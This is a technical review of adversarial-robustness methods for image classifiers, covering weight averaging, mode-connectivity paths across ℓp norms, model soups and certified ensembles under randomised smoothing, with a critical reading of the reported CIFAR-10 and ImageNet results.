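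The ordinary EMA improved the best version by 8 points but collapsed with the rest, since by the end it contained only networks that had already failed. The variable version reduces the influence of such networks. At each step it divides the accuracy on the attacked training images by the accuracy on the clean ones. A high ratio means that the attack has become ineffective, so the current weights are suspect. If the ratio $\Lambda$ reaches a threshold $\nu$, the decay rate rises from $\kappa$ to

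$$\tilde\kappa=\frac{\Lambda}{\nu}\,\kappa ,$$

and the newest weights count for less. With $\kappa=0.999$, this formula exceeds 1 as soon as the ratio is about 0.1% above the threshold, so an implementation presumably needs a cap. The check itself requires no extra attacks, because the training step has already produced the attacked images.

### Averaging in the strongest single networks

Some of the strongest single networks use weight averaging. Gowal and colleagues used it in their record CIFAR-10 networks of 2020, which reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra data and 65.88% with it. These networks also used TRADES, a larger architecture and a smoother activation function, so averaging accounts for only part of their lead. The network that led RobustBench in April 2026 is also a running average of the weights from one run. These are only examples, but they mean that an ensemble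 has to beat single networks that already include this gain. The gain may be small for networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, because more data reduces the overfitting that averaging corrects.

### Snapshots without adversarial training

*Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble* (Wang, 2021) makes the more ambitious claim that snapshots can make a network robust without any adversarial training. Wang averaged the outputs of networks saved at the last few training steps, typically 10 or 20 of them, and reported 5 to 30 points more accuracy under attack. The abstract describes this as a gain over traditional adversarial training, but the experiments compare the ensemble with an ordinary network, so they don't show that snapshots can replace adversarial training.

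The attacks were also very weak. Wang lists AutoAttack among the methods but reports results only for a single-step attack and a two-step PGD attack, both on small networks at budgets up to ε = 0.04. The PGD attack had no random start and used a step size of 0.02. At ε = 0.01, each step can move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the second step can't refine the first. This may be why the two attacks gave similar results.

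Some of Wang's own results suggest that the ensemble mostly steadied a noisy network. At ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, networks trained with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, had about 20% accuracy, and the ensemble added roughly 10 points. Networks trained without momentum had about 30% alone and gained much less. The number of snapshots made almost no difference, and the gain was larger at higher learning rates, where the weights fluctuate more from step to step.

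The claim is also doubtful because stronger attacks reduced other ordinary ensembles, made of separately trained networks, to less than 3% accuracy in both the DVERGE and DeepMind experiments. Wang used a smaller architecture, so the scores are not directly comparable, but snapshots taken a few steps apart are much more alike than separately trained networks and should be easier to fool at the same time.

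## Can a better model be found on a path between two robust models?

Networks from separate training runs are usually too far apart in weight space to average directly. Mode connectivity means that a curve through weight space can often join two such networks while the loss stays low along the whole curve. Every point on the curve is a complete set of weights, so a developer with two trained networks can search along the curve for a better one.

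Robustness researchers have mostly used these paths to look for a network that resists ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks at once. On CIFAR-10 they report gains of up to 6 percentage points over a single network. The gains are smaller compared with newer single-network methods, and a later test on CIFAR-100 showed no gain in the worst case.

### A curve through weight space

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of two trained networks. The usual path between them is a smooth curve with one bend, called a quadratic Bézier curve. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 gives the position along it:

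$$\phi_\omega(t)=2t(1-t)\,\omega+(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+t^2\,\theta_2 .$$

The curve gives one network at $t=0$ and the other at $t=1$. In between, it bends towards $\omega$, a third set of weights. At $t=0.5$ the network's weights are 25% $\theta_1$, 50% $\omega$ and 25% $\theta_2$.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $(a^2+b^2-1)^2$, which is zero on a circle of radius 1. Two trained models sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Halfway along the straight line between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 1. With the bend at (0, 2), the curve's midpoint is (0, 1), where the loss is 0, and the loss never exceeds 0.0625 on the curve.

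To find a good bend, the developer keeps the endpoints fixed and minimises the average loss along the curve:

$$\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\phi_\omega(t);\,x,y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, the training code draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1, builds the network at $t$, computes its loss and passes the gradient back to $\omega$. The chain rule multiplies this gradient by $2t(1-t)$, which is 0.5 in the middle and 0.18 at $t=0.1$, so draws near the ends barely move the bend. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* that the original proposal spread the draws evenly along the length of the curve. The distribution this requires is hard to compute because it changes whenever the bend moves, so researchers draw $t$ uniformly instead.

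### The barrier between ordinary and robust networks

Zhao and colleagues connected an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one with a path trained on unaltered images. The loss on unaltered images stayed low along the path, but the robust loss, measured on images attacked at each point, showed a barrier, a stretch of high loss between the two ends. The robust loss correlated strongly with the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels), which measures how sharply the loss curves as the image changes.

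They interpret the barrier as a geometric picture of the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. However, the networks in the middle of the path weren't trained to resist attacks, so the result doesn't show that every path between the two networks has a barrier. A path trained on attacked images might avoid it.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a path can contain networks without a flaw that both endpoints share. Zhao and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 networks with a backdoor, a small trigger pattern that made them predict a fixed class at least 98% of the time. They trained a path between the networks on 2,500 clean images, and at $t=0.1$ the trigger worked 1.1% of the time, with 88% clean accuracy. With only 50 clean images, the path network had 63% clean accuracy, compared with 46% for ordinary fine-tuning, and both removed the backdoor about equally well. But clean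 data can help to remove a planted flaw like a backdoor, whereas ordinary training on clean data produces adversarial weaknesses.

### Resisting several norms with one network

Adversarial training against one norm gives limited protection against the others, so researchers test networks under several norms and summarise the results in two ways. Worst-norm accuracy is the lowest of the robust accuracies measured under each norm. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack, so it measures robustness to an attacker who can choose the norm for each image. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the worst-norm accuracy is 60%, but the union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many images fail under both.

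Single-network methods differ in how they combine the attacks during training. MAX runs a full attack for each norm and trains on the one with the highest loss. SAT picks one norm at random for each batch. Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020, makes the choice inside the attack:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Take one step suited to each norm, and project each result back into that norm's budget.
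3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The attack can therefore switch norms partway through. Each step needs one gradient, plus a forward pass for each candidate.

### Robust mode connectivity

Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Exploring Diversified Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks via Robust Mode Connectivity*, found ordinary mode connectivity inadequate under attack, so they trained the path on attacked images. For a set of norms $P$, their method looks for the bend that solves

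$$\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{p\in P}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}L(\phi_\omega(t);\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

The version for two norms works as follows:

1. Train one network against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ2 attacks, for 150 epochs each.
2. Hold both fixed and train the bend for 50 epochs. For each batch, draw $t$, build that network, attack it with MSD over both norms, and update $\omega$.
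3. Measure the networks along the path under each attack, and keep the one with the highest worst-norm accuracy.

Each endpoint was weaker against the norm not used in its training, but the best network on the path had 48.19% worst-norm accuracy. Training the path for 100 or 150 epochs made the curve smoother but left the best network about as robust.

A longer version of the work adds a second phase, which uses good points on one path to produce the endpoints of the next. In the two-norm case, Wang, Li and Liu took one network from near $t=0.3$ and another from near $t=0.8$, trained one against ℓ∞ and the other against ℓ2 for 50 more epochs, and connected the results with a new path. The best point on the new path had 48.89% worst-norm accuracy, compared with 48.80% when both networks started from the same point. They attribute the difference to a more diverse population, but it is about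 nine of the 10,000 test images.

With three norms, the second phase needs more paths:

1. Train three networks for 50 epochs each, against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1.
2. Train one path between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 networks, and another between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks.
3. Take a good point from each path and train it for 50 epochs against the norm its path left out: ℓ∞ for the ℓ2–ℓ1 path and ℓ2 for the ℓ∞–ℓ1 path.
4. Train a final path between these two networks against all three norms, and choose the best point.

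Self-robust mode connectivity avoids training every endpoint from scratch. It trains one network against ℓ∞ attacks for 50 epochs, retrains copies against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks for five epochs each, and connects each copy to the original by a path.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for a 110-layer ResNet under PGD. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2, which is twice the usual ℓ2 budget. For rows where training used two norms, the worst-norm column covers only ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The union column always covers all three norms.

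| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% | 16.61% | 21.85% |
| MSD, two norms | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% | 45.92% | 34.37% |
| Path, phase one, two norms | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% | 48.19% | 36.30% |
| Path, phase two, two norms | 81.36% | 48.89% | 49.03% | 38.83% | 48.89% | 36.86% |
| MSD, three norms | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 40.14% | 38.35% |
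| Path, phase two, three norms | 81.76% | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 46.21% | 41.47% |
| The same, with the shortcut | 80.39% | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 46.10% | 42.03% |

The path networks beat MSD in worst-norm accuracy by 2 to 3 points with two norms and by 6 points with three, with similar clean accuracy. Much of this gain comes from a better balance between the norms. In phase one, the path network was slightly weaker than MSD under ℓ∞ but 2.7 points stronger under ℓ2, so its worst-norm accuracy was higher. With three norms, union accuracy was only 3.1 points higher than MSD's, about half the gain in worst-norm accuracy. The shortcut lost almost nothing on either measure.

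One entry in the table must be wrong, because the network trained only against ℓ∞ can't have 21.85% union accuracy if it classifies only 16.61% of images correctly under the ℓ1 attack alone. The error affects the weakest baseline, not the main comparison, but it is a reason to be cautious about differences of a point or less.

### Stronger attacks and a newer rival

All the scores above come from PGD. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓp Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) also evaluates with AutoAttack and tests a variant that needs less computation, efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC). ERMC trains one network against ℓ∞, retrains a copy against ℓ1 for ten epochs, and trains the path between them against only these two norms.

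ERMC leaves out ℓ2 because of a theorem that Croce and Hein proved in 2020. If a linear classifier resists every ℓ1 change up to $\varepsilon_1$ and every ℓ∞ change up to $\varepsilon_\infty$, it also resists any weighted average of two such changes, because its score on the average is the average of its scores. These averages include every ℓp change of size up to

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\beta+\beta^q\right)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

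where β is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. For $\varepsilon_1=12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=8/255$, the ratio is 382.5, so β is 0.5 and the ℓ2 radius is about 0.61. That covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but not the budget of 1 in these experiments, and for neural networks the result can only be a rough guide.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, except for the union column, which uses PGD. Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) is a more recent single-network method that fine-tunes a robust network against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. The ERMC ensembles average the outputs of three or five networks from the path.

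| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst norm | Union (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ training only | 85.00% | 46.02% | 20.86% | 10.45% | 10.45% | 21.85% |
| MSD | 81.35% | 37.87% | 45.90% | 45.27% | 37.87% | 38.35% |
| E-AT | 79.30% | 41.41% | 46.50% | 47.82% | 41.41% | 41.08% |
| ERMC, one network | 82.66% | 44.88% | 45.88% | 43.97% | 43.97% | 41.94% |
| ERMC, three networks | 79.61% | 42.88% | 44.57% | 47.37% | 42.88% | 45.27% |
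| ERMC, five networks | 79.41% | 49.33% | 50.55% | 52.41% | 49.33% | 51.41% |

The single path network kept its 6-point lead over MSD under AutoAttack. It led E-AT by 2.6 points in worst-norm accuracy and 0.9 points in union accuracy, but was weaker under both ℓ2 and ℓ1. Its clearest advantage over E-AT was its clean accuracy, which was 3.4 points higher.

The ensemble results are harder to believe. Wang, Li and Hero write that robustness improves as the number of networks grows, but under AutoAttack the three-network ensemble was less robust than the single network in the worst norm. Two more networks from the same path added 6.5 points. The five-network ensemble even beat the network trained only against ℓ∞ by 3.3 points under ℓ∞ attacks.

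Accuracy under ℓ∞ also fell by more than 6 points for both ensembles when AutoAttack replaced PGD, compared with 1.7 to 3 points for the single networks. PGD was therefore an especially weak test of the ensembles, and their union scores are too high. For three networks, the union score of 45.27% exceeds the 42.88% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ alone. AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of ensembles that average outputs, as Yu and colleagues showed with MORA. An attack like MORA would be a better test of the 49.33% result.

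### What else could explain the gain?

Both studies plot accuracy along the path on test images, and neither describes a separate validation set for choosing the best $t$. If the same images were used both to choose $t$ and to report the score, the score is slightly too high. The bias is probably well under one percentage point, because neighbouring networks on a path make mostly the same errors, but several of the claimed gains are also under one point.

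Robust overfitting could matter more. The baselines trained for 200 epochs, and if the MSD score comes from the end of training, early stopping might have raised it by several points. Choosing a point on the path already works a little like early stopping. Every point on the path is also a weighted average of three sets of weights, and averaging alone can improve robust accuracy. A fairer baseline would be MSD with early stopping and weight averaging.

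It would also help to compare the trained path with a straight line between the two endpoints. ERMC makes its second endpoint by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the first, so the two networks are probably close enough to average their weights directly. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the 50 epochs of path training add.

### A test on CIFAR-100

*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests ERMC and MSD as baselines on CIFAR-100, using a Wide ResNet and AutoAttack with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ren Wang also led the earlier studies, so the researchers had no obvious reason to handicap ERMC.

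| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERMC | 55.7% | 18.3% | 35.9% | 17.4% |
| MSD | 54.7% | 17.6% | 33.2% | 24.9% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 19.7% | 36.5% | 28.4% |

ERMC's worst-norm accuracy was 17.4% and MSD's was 17.6%, so the 6-point lead from CIFAR-10 was gone. The path network was slightly better under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but 7 points worse under ℓ1.

Zhang and Wang argue that picking one point wastes the rest of the path. Networks near the ℓ1 end resist ℓ1 attacks best, those near the ℓ∞ end resist ℓ∞ attacks best, and ℓ2 robustness peaks at two places in between. Their alternative is a mixture of experts, a network in which a small router sends each input through one of several parallel versions of a layer. The construction has four steps:

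1. Keep only path networks whose worst-norm accuracy on validation images is within 2 points of the best.
2. Among these, find the best network on clean images and the best under each of the three norms.
3. Give the three layers most sensitive to attacks four versions each, copied from those four networks, and take every other layer from one shared network.
4. Fine-tune the routers and the copied layers on clean and attacked images.

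The restriction in step 1 guards against attacks that steer the router to the wrong expert. If an ℓ∞ attack can send an image to an expert that only resists ℓ1 changes, the whole network fails.

Robust CurveMoE beat the stronger baseline's union accuracy by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But it has more weights than the baselines and an extra stage of training. The router picks one version with a hard switch, which, like a majority vote, gives an attacker almost no useful gradient. A convincing test would also attack a copy of the network that blends the four versions smoothly.

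The same paper shows that most of the bend's weights can stay fixed. Zhang and Wang trained only the 30% of weights with the largest gradients at the start, which cut path-training time by 36% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on clean images and under each attack. Training a random 30% instead lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.4 points. Let $\omega^*$ be the fully trained bend and $\Delta$ the change that training made to it. The gradient is zero at $\omega^*$, so moving a small distance $d$ away raises the loss by at most $\frac{L}{2}d^2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Freezing some weights raises the loss by at most this much, with $d$ equal to the length of the part of $\Delta$ that belongs to the frozen weights. The best weights to freeze are therefore those that training would hardly have moved, and small starting gradients are a quick way to guess which ones these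 are.

### Robust model soups

A model soup is a weighted sum of the weights of several networks that started from the same trained network:

$$\theta^{w}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta^i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

A model soup is a point on a straight line (or in a flat region) between the networks, so it needs no path training. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks with different kinds of robustness. On CIFAR-10 they trained a Wide ResNet against one norm for 200 epochs, fine-tuned copies against each of the other norms for ten epochs, and mixed the resulting networks. The shared starting point keeps the networks compatible.

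Changing the mixing weights shifted robustness smoothly from one norm to another. For the similar pairs, ℓ2 with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 with ℓ1, some mixtures were more robust than the specialists at either end. For ℓ∞ with ℓ1, a single network trained against both norms, with either MAX or SAT, did better than any mixture.

With all three norms, the best soup had 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for MAX. According to the supplement to *Seasoning Model Soups* (2023), the attack on the three-norm soups was an adaptive-step version of PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, run on 1,000 images. The 5-point gap is large enough to matter even with that few images. Path networks had a similar union accuracy of 41% to 42%, but against an ℓ2 budget twice as large, so the scores aren't comparable. The best soup contained only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks, which fits the reasoning behind ERMC.

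A soup's main advantage is that a developer can change the balance between norms without more training, whereas SAT requires a new network for each balance. Mixtures can also lie outside the path between the two original networks. Croce and colleagues mixed an ℓ∞ network with its ℓ2-tuned copy to find the mixture with the highest ℓ∞ robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture gave the ℓ∞ network a weight of 0.9. On ImageNet, the best weight was above 1, which means subtracting part of the change made by ℓ2 fine-tuning from the ℓ∞ network.

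### Soups against output ensembles

Croce and colleagues compared a soup with an ensemble of the same networks on naturally altered images, not adversarial ones. The four networks were vision transformers, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and three copies of it fine-tuned, respectively, against ℓ2 attacks, against ℓ1 attacks and on clean images. The eight test sets were ImageNet and variants of it, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. To choose the mixing weights, they tried 460 combinations on about 1,000 labelled images from each set.

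| Model | Forward passes | Mean accuracy on eight test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 55.84% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 1 | 56.09% |
| Average of the four networks' outputs | 4 | 60.02% |
| One soup for all test sets | 1 | 59.46% |
| A separate soup for each test set | 1 | 64.24% |

A single soup came within 0.6 points of the ensemble with a quarter of the computation. The separate soups beat the ensemble by 4.2 points, but they were chosen using labelled images from each test set, while the ensemble used none. On one set, whose images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, the search also used the same images as the test. Without that set, the lead is 3.2 points.

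These scores don't show which method is better under attack. The closest adversarial evidence is from Wang and Wang, who found that averaging weights from one training run gave a more robust model than their ensembles of separately trained networks. Soups combine networks that are further apart, so this result may not apply to them.

### Soups that differ in one token

A developer can also mix only a tiny part of a network. Alongside the image patches, a vision transformer processes one extra learned vector, the classification token. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained a transformer with two such tokens, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$, and shared all the other weights $\psi$ between them:

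$$\alpha\,L\left(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\right)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\left(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\right)$$

An adapter is a small part that switches a shared network between tasks. Here the adapter is a token, which adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. With the clean token, the network reached 83.56% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 0.92 points more than after ordinary training. With the adversarial token, it reached 49.87% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255, close to the result of ordinary adversarial training.

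The transformer needed some separate weights for clean and attacked images, because a fully shared one trained on both lost all its robustness. Separate scales and offsets in the normalisation layers gave clean and robust accuracy similar to that of separate tokens, but Rebuffi and colleagues chose tokens because they add the fewest parameters. The training attacks also had to be strong enough. With single-step attacks, clean accuracy was more than a point lower than with ordinary training, and the adversarial token gave no robustness, probably because of catastrophic overfitting.

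The soup replaces the token with $\beta\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\phi_{\text{adv}}$, so β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy in a single forward pass. No value of β gives both 83.56% clean accuracy and 49.87% robust accuracy, because each score comes from a different token.

Rebuffi and colleagues also mixed an ordinary network with a separately trained robust one, but that soup failed. This fits the barrier Zhao and colleagues found between such networks. The successful soups all mixed networks that shared either a starting point or nearly all their weights.

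## Can an ensemble's robustness be proven?

Attacks can only put an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified defences prove a lower bound that holds against every attack within a stated budget. For large networks the main method is randomised smoothing, in which the defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It works with any classifier, including an ensemble, and an ensemble's answers vary less under noise than a single network's. On CIFAR-10, averaging several networks has increased the average radius of provable robustness by up to 21%, but training a single network better has increased it more.

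### From noisy votes to a radius

Take any classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier then predicts its most common class. The smoothed classifier always predicts that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $p$ is above 1/2, no change with an ℓ2 length below

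$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, which is 0 at $p=0.5$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. With σ = 0.25, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the certified radius $R$ from 0.21 to 0.32.

The proof rests on the fact that an attacker who changes the image by δ only moves the centre of the noise. The old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. The worst case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, for which the share of votes falls to

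$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This reaches 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|_2=R$. For example, with $p=0.9$ and σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.2 leaves the winning class with at least 68% of the votes. Earlier bounds were valid but loose, and Cohen and colleagues derived the first optimal one, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). Their bound is optimal given only $p$ and σ, so a particular network may be more robust than its certificate.

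Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. The usual procedure picks the class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound on $p$. This bound has a 0.1% chance of being too high. If it is not above 1/2, the classifier abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Raising that limit without more noise takes exponentially more copies, as *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) points out.

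Researchers report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, meaning the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. At $r=0$ this is its clean accuracy. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

### Why averaging networks raises p

Suppose three networks each classify 80% of the noisy copies correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right on 89.6% of the copies, which increases the radius from 0.21 to 0.31 at σ = 0.25. Real networks make many of the same errors, so the gain is smaller.

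Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, worked out how the overlap matters. They consider the margin between the score of the most common class and that of a rival class, which varies from one noisy copy to the next. Averaging the scores of $K$ similar networks leaves the mean margin unchanged and multiplies its variance by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(K-1)}{K},$$

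where ζ is the correlation between two networks' scores. For five networks with ζ = 0.5, the factor is 0.6. It can never fall below ζ, however many networks the developer adds.

If the margin follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and only one rival class matters, then $p=\Phi(m/s)$ and $R=\sigma m/s$. Multiplying the variance by 0.6 therefore multiplies the radius by $1/\sqrt{0.6}$, or 1.29. If a single network has $p=0.8$ and a radius of 0.21, the ensemble has $p=0.86$ and a radius of 0.27. But if the mean margin is negative, a smaller variance lowers $p$, so averaging doesn't help on images that the networks usually get wrong.

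Horváth and colleagues fitted their model to 50 small networks on one CIFAR-10 image. Using 50 networks instead of one raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with one network raised it by 28%. Extra networks increase $p$ itself, while extra copies only improve the estimate of $p$.

Their networks differed only in their random training seed. Such ensembles failed under strong attacks in the DeepMind and DVERGE experiments because the same change to an input could fool every member. With smoothing, the members only need to make different errors on random noise, and the theorem then covers the worst-case change.

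### What plain averaging adds

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) proposes SWEEN, a weighted average of already trained networks, with weights chosen to minimise the average's loss on noisy images. The variance argument applies to SWEEN because the certification procedure counts the class that the ensemble picks on each noisy copy. The paper also notes that smoothing the averaged probabilities gives the same result as averaging the smoothed networks. This identity doesn't explain the gain by itself, because an average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them.

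The table shows CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. All the ensembles contain ResNets, and the SWEEN rows compare the ensemble with the best member at each radius.

| Ensemble | Training of the members | ACR, single | ACR, ensemble | Certified at radius 1, single | Certified at radius 1, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEEN, 8 networks | Noisy images | 0.581 | 0.691 | 24.9% | 32.6% |
| Horváth and colleagues, 10 networks | Noisy images | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
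| SWEEN, 6 networks | MACER | 0.701 | 0.751 | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Horváth and colleagues, 10 networks | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Horváth and colleagues, 10 networks | SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |

MACER training enlarges the certified radius directly, Consistency penalises predictions that change between noisy copies, and SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. All three make a single network steadier under noise, which probably leaves less variance for averaging to remove. Averaging then raises ACR by only 3% to 7%, compared with about 20% after plain noise training. Horváth and colleagues summarise their gains as 5% to 21%, but the SmoothAdv row gives 3%. A single network trained with Consistency had a larger ACR than either ensemble trained on noisy images alone.

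On ImageNet at σ = 1, averaging three ResNet-50s trained with Consistency raised the ACR from 1.022 for a single network to 1.108. On CIFAR-10, averaging three 20-layer networks trained on noisy images beat a 110-layer network with about twice as many weights as the three combined. With Consistency training, it took five 20-layer networks to beat the 110-layer one, and together they had 79% as many weights.

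Horváth and colleagues don't compare their numbers with SWEEN's. They argue that Liu and colleagues ignored the uncertainty from sampling, so their results describe average robustness and don't guarantee robustness for individual images. But Liu and colleagues report using Cohen and colleagues' procedure with a 0.1% failure probability, so the objection seems to apply more to their theory than to their experimental results.

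### Training for diversity and margin

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked what properties the members need. For one rival class, let $\bar m$ be the members' average margin on an image, measured in probabilities, and let $\bar g$ be the average of the margins' gradients. If each member's output is β-smooth (the limit on gradient changes that *TRS* also uses), the ensemble is robust up to an ℓ2 radius $r$ whenever, for every rival class,

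$$\|\bar g\|_2\le\frac{\bar m}{r}-\beta r .$$

Moving by $r$ can lower the margin by at most $r\|\bar g\|_2+\beta r^2$, and the inequality ensures that the margin is large enough to absorb this decrease. They also prove that the same inequality with a plus sign before $\beta r$ is a necessary condition. For linear members, $\beta$ is zero, so the two conditions coincide.

Yang and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for a certifiably robust ensemble. This is slightly stronger than their theorem, which limits only the length of the average gradient. As with *TRS*, a single network with short gradients can also meet the condition.

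Gaussian smoothing makes β equal to $2/\sigma^2$. Since $\bar m$ can't exceed 1, the sufficient condition can't prove a radius above $\sigma/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71σ), while the voting procedure can reach 3.8σ. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to training than for certification. Yang and colleagues certify their ensembles with ordinary randomised smoothing.

Their diversity-regularised training (DRT) adds two terms to the loss for each pair of members that classify a noisy image correctly:

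$$\rho_1\,\|g_i+g_j\|_2-\rho_2\,(m_i+m_j)$$

Here $m_i$ is member $i$'s margin over its second most likely class, and $g_i$ is the gradient of that margin. The constants $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ weight the two terms. The table shows the certified accuracy of three-member ensembles that use SmoothAdv as the base training method. Each entry is the best result from several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole row.

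| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10, plain average | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet, one network | 54.6% | 49.0% | 43.8% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet, plain average | 55.2% | 50.2% | 44.4% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, DRT | 49.8% | 46.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

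On CIFAR-10, DRT improved on the plain average at every radius. On ImageNet, it gained 2 points at radius 2 but lost more than 5 points of clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues also understate the plain average. They say its gains are usually less than 2%, but in their own CIFAR-10 results it adds about 6 points at radii 0.5 and 1 when the members are trained on noisy images.

### A different noise level for each member

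Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, certify an ensemble of five networks with the same theorem and ℓ2 radius formula, but change how the members are trained. Each network gets its own noise level, within 50% of a base value, and learns from a teacher network's class probabilities instead of hard labels. These probabilities are softened by a different amount for each member. The ensemble combines its members' predictions either by a vote weighted by each member's certified accuracy on validation images, or by the geometric median of their probability vectors, which a few extreme members can't change much.

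The weighted vote did best at large radii, and the geometric median did best at small ones. Sadig and colleagues report gains over both a single smoothed network and SWEEN, but their versions of these baselines are much weaker than those Liu and colleagues reported six years earlier. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.

| Method | Tested by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
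| One network | Sadig and colleagues | 15% | 11% |
| SWEEN | Sadig and colleagues | 20% | 16% |
| CEAR, weighted vote | Sadig and colleagues | 23% | 20% |
| One ResNet-110 | Liu and colleagues | 25.0% | 24.6% |
| SWEEN, 6 networks | Liu and colleagues | 31.0% | 27.3% |

CEAR's weighted vote was less robust than the single network of Liu and colleagues, although both used the same 110-layer architecture. Sadig and colleagues don't state how many noisy copies they used or their failure probability, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. One baseline's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, also rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, which is impossible because certified accuracy can't increase with radius. The results suggest that varied noise levels may help at large radii, but they don't show an advance over earlier ensembles.

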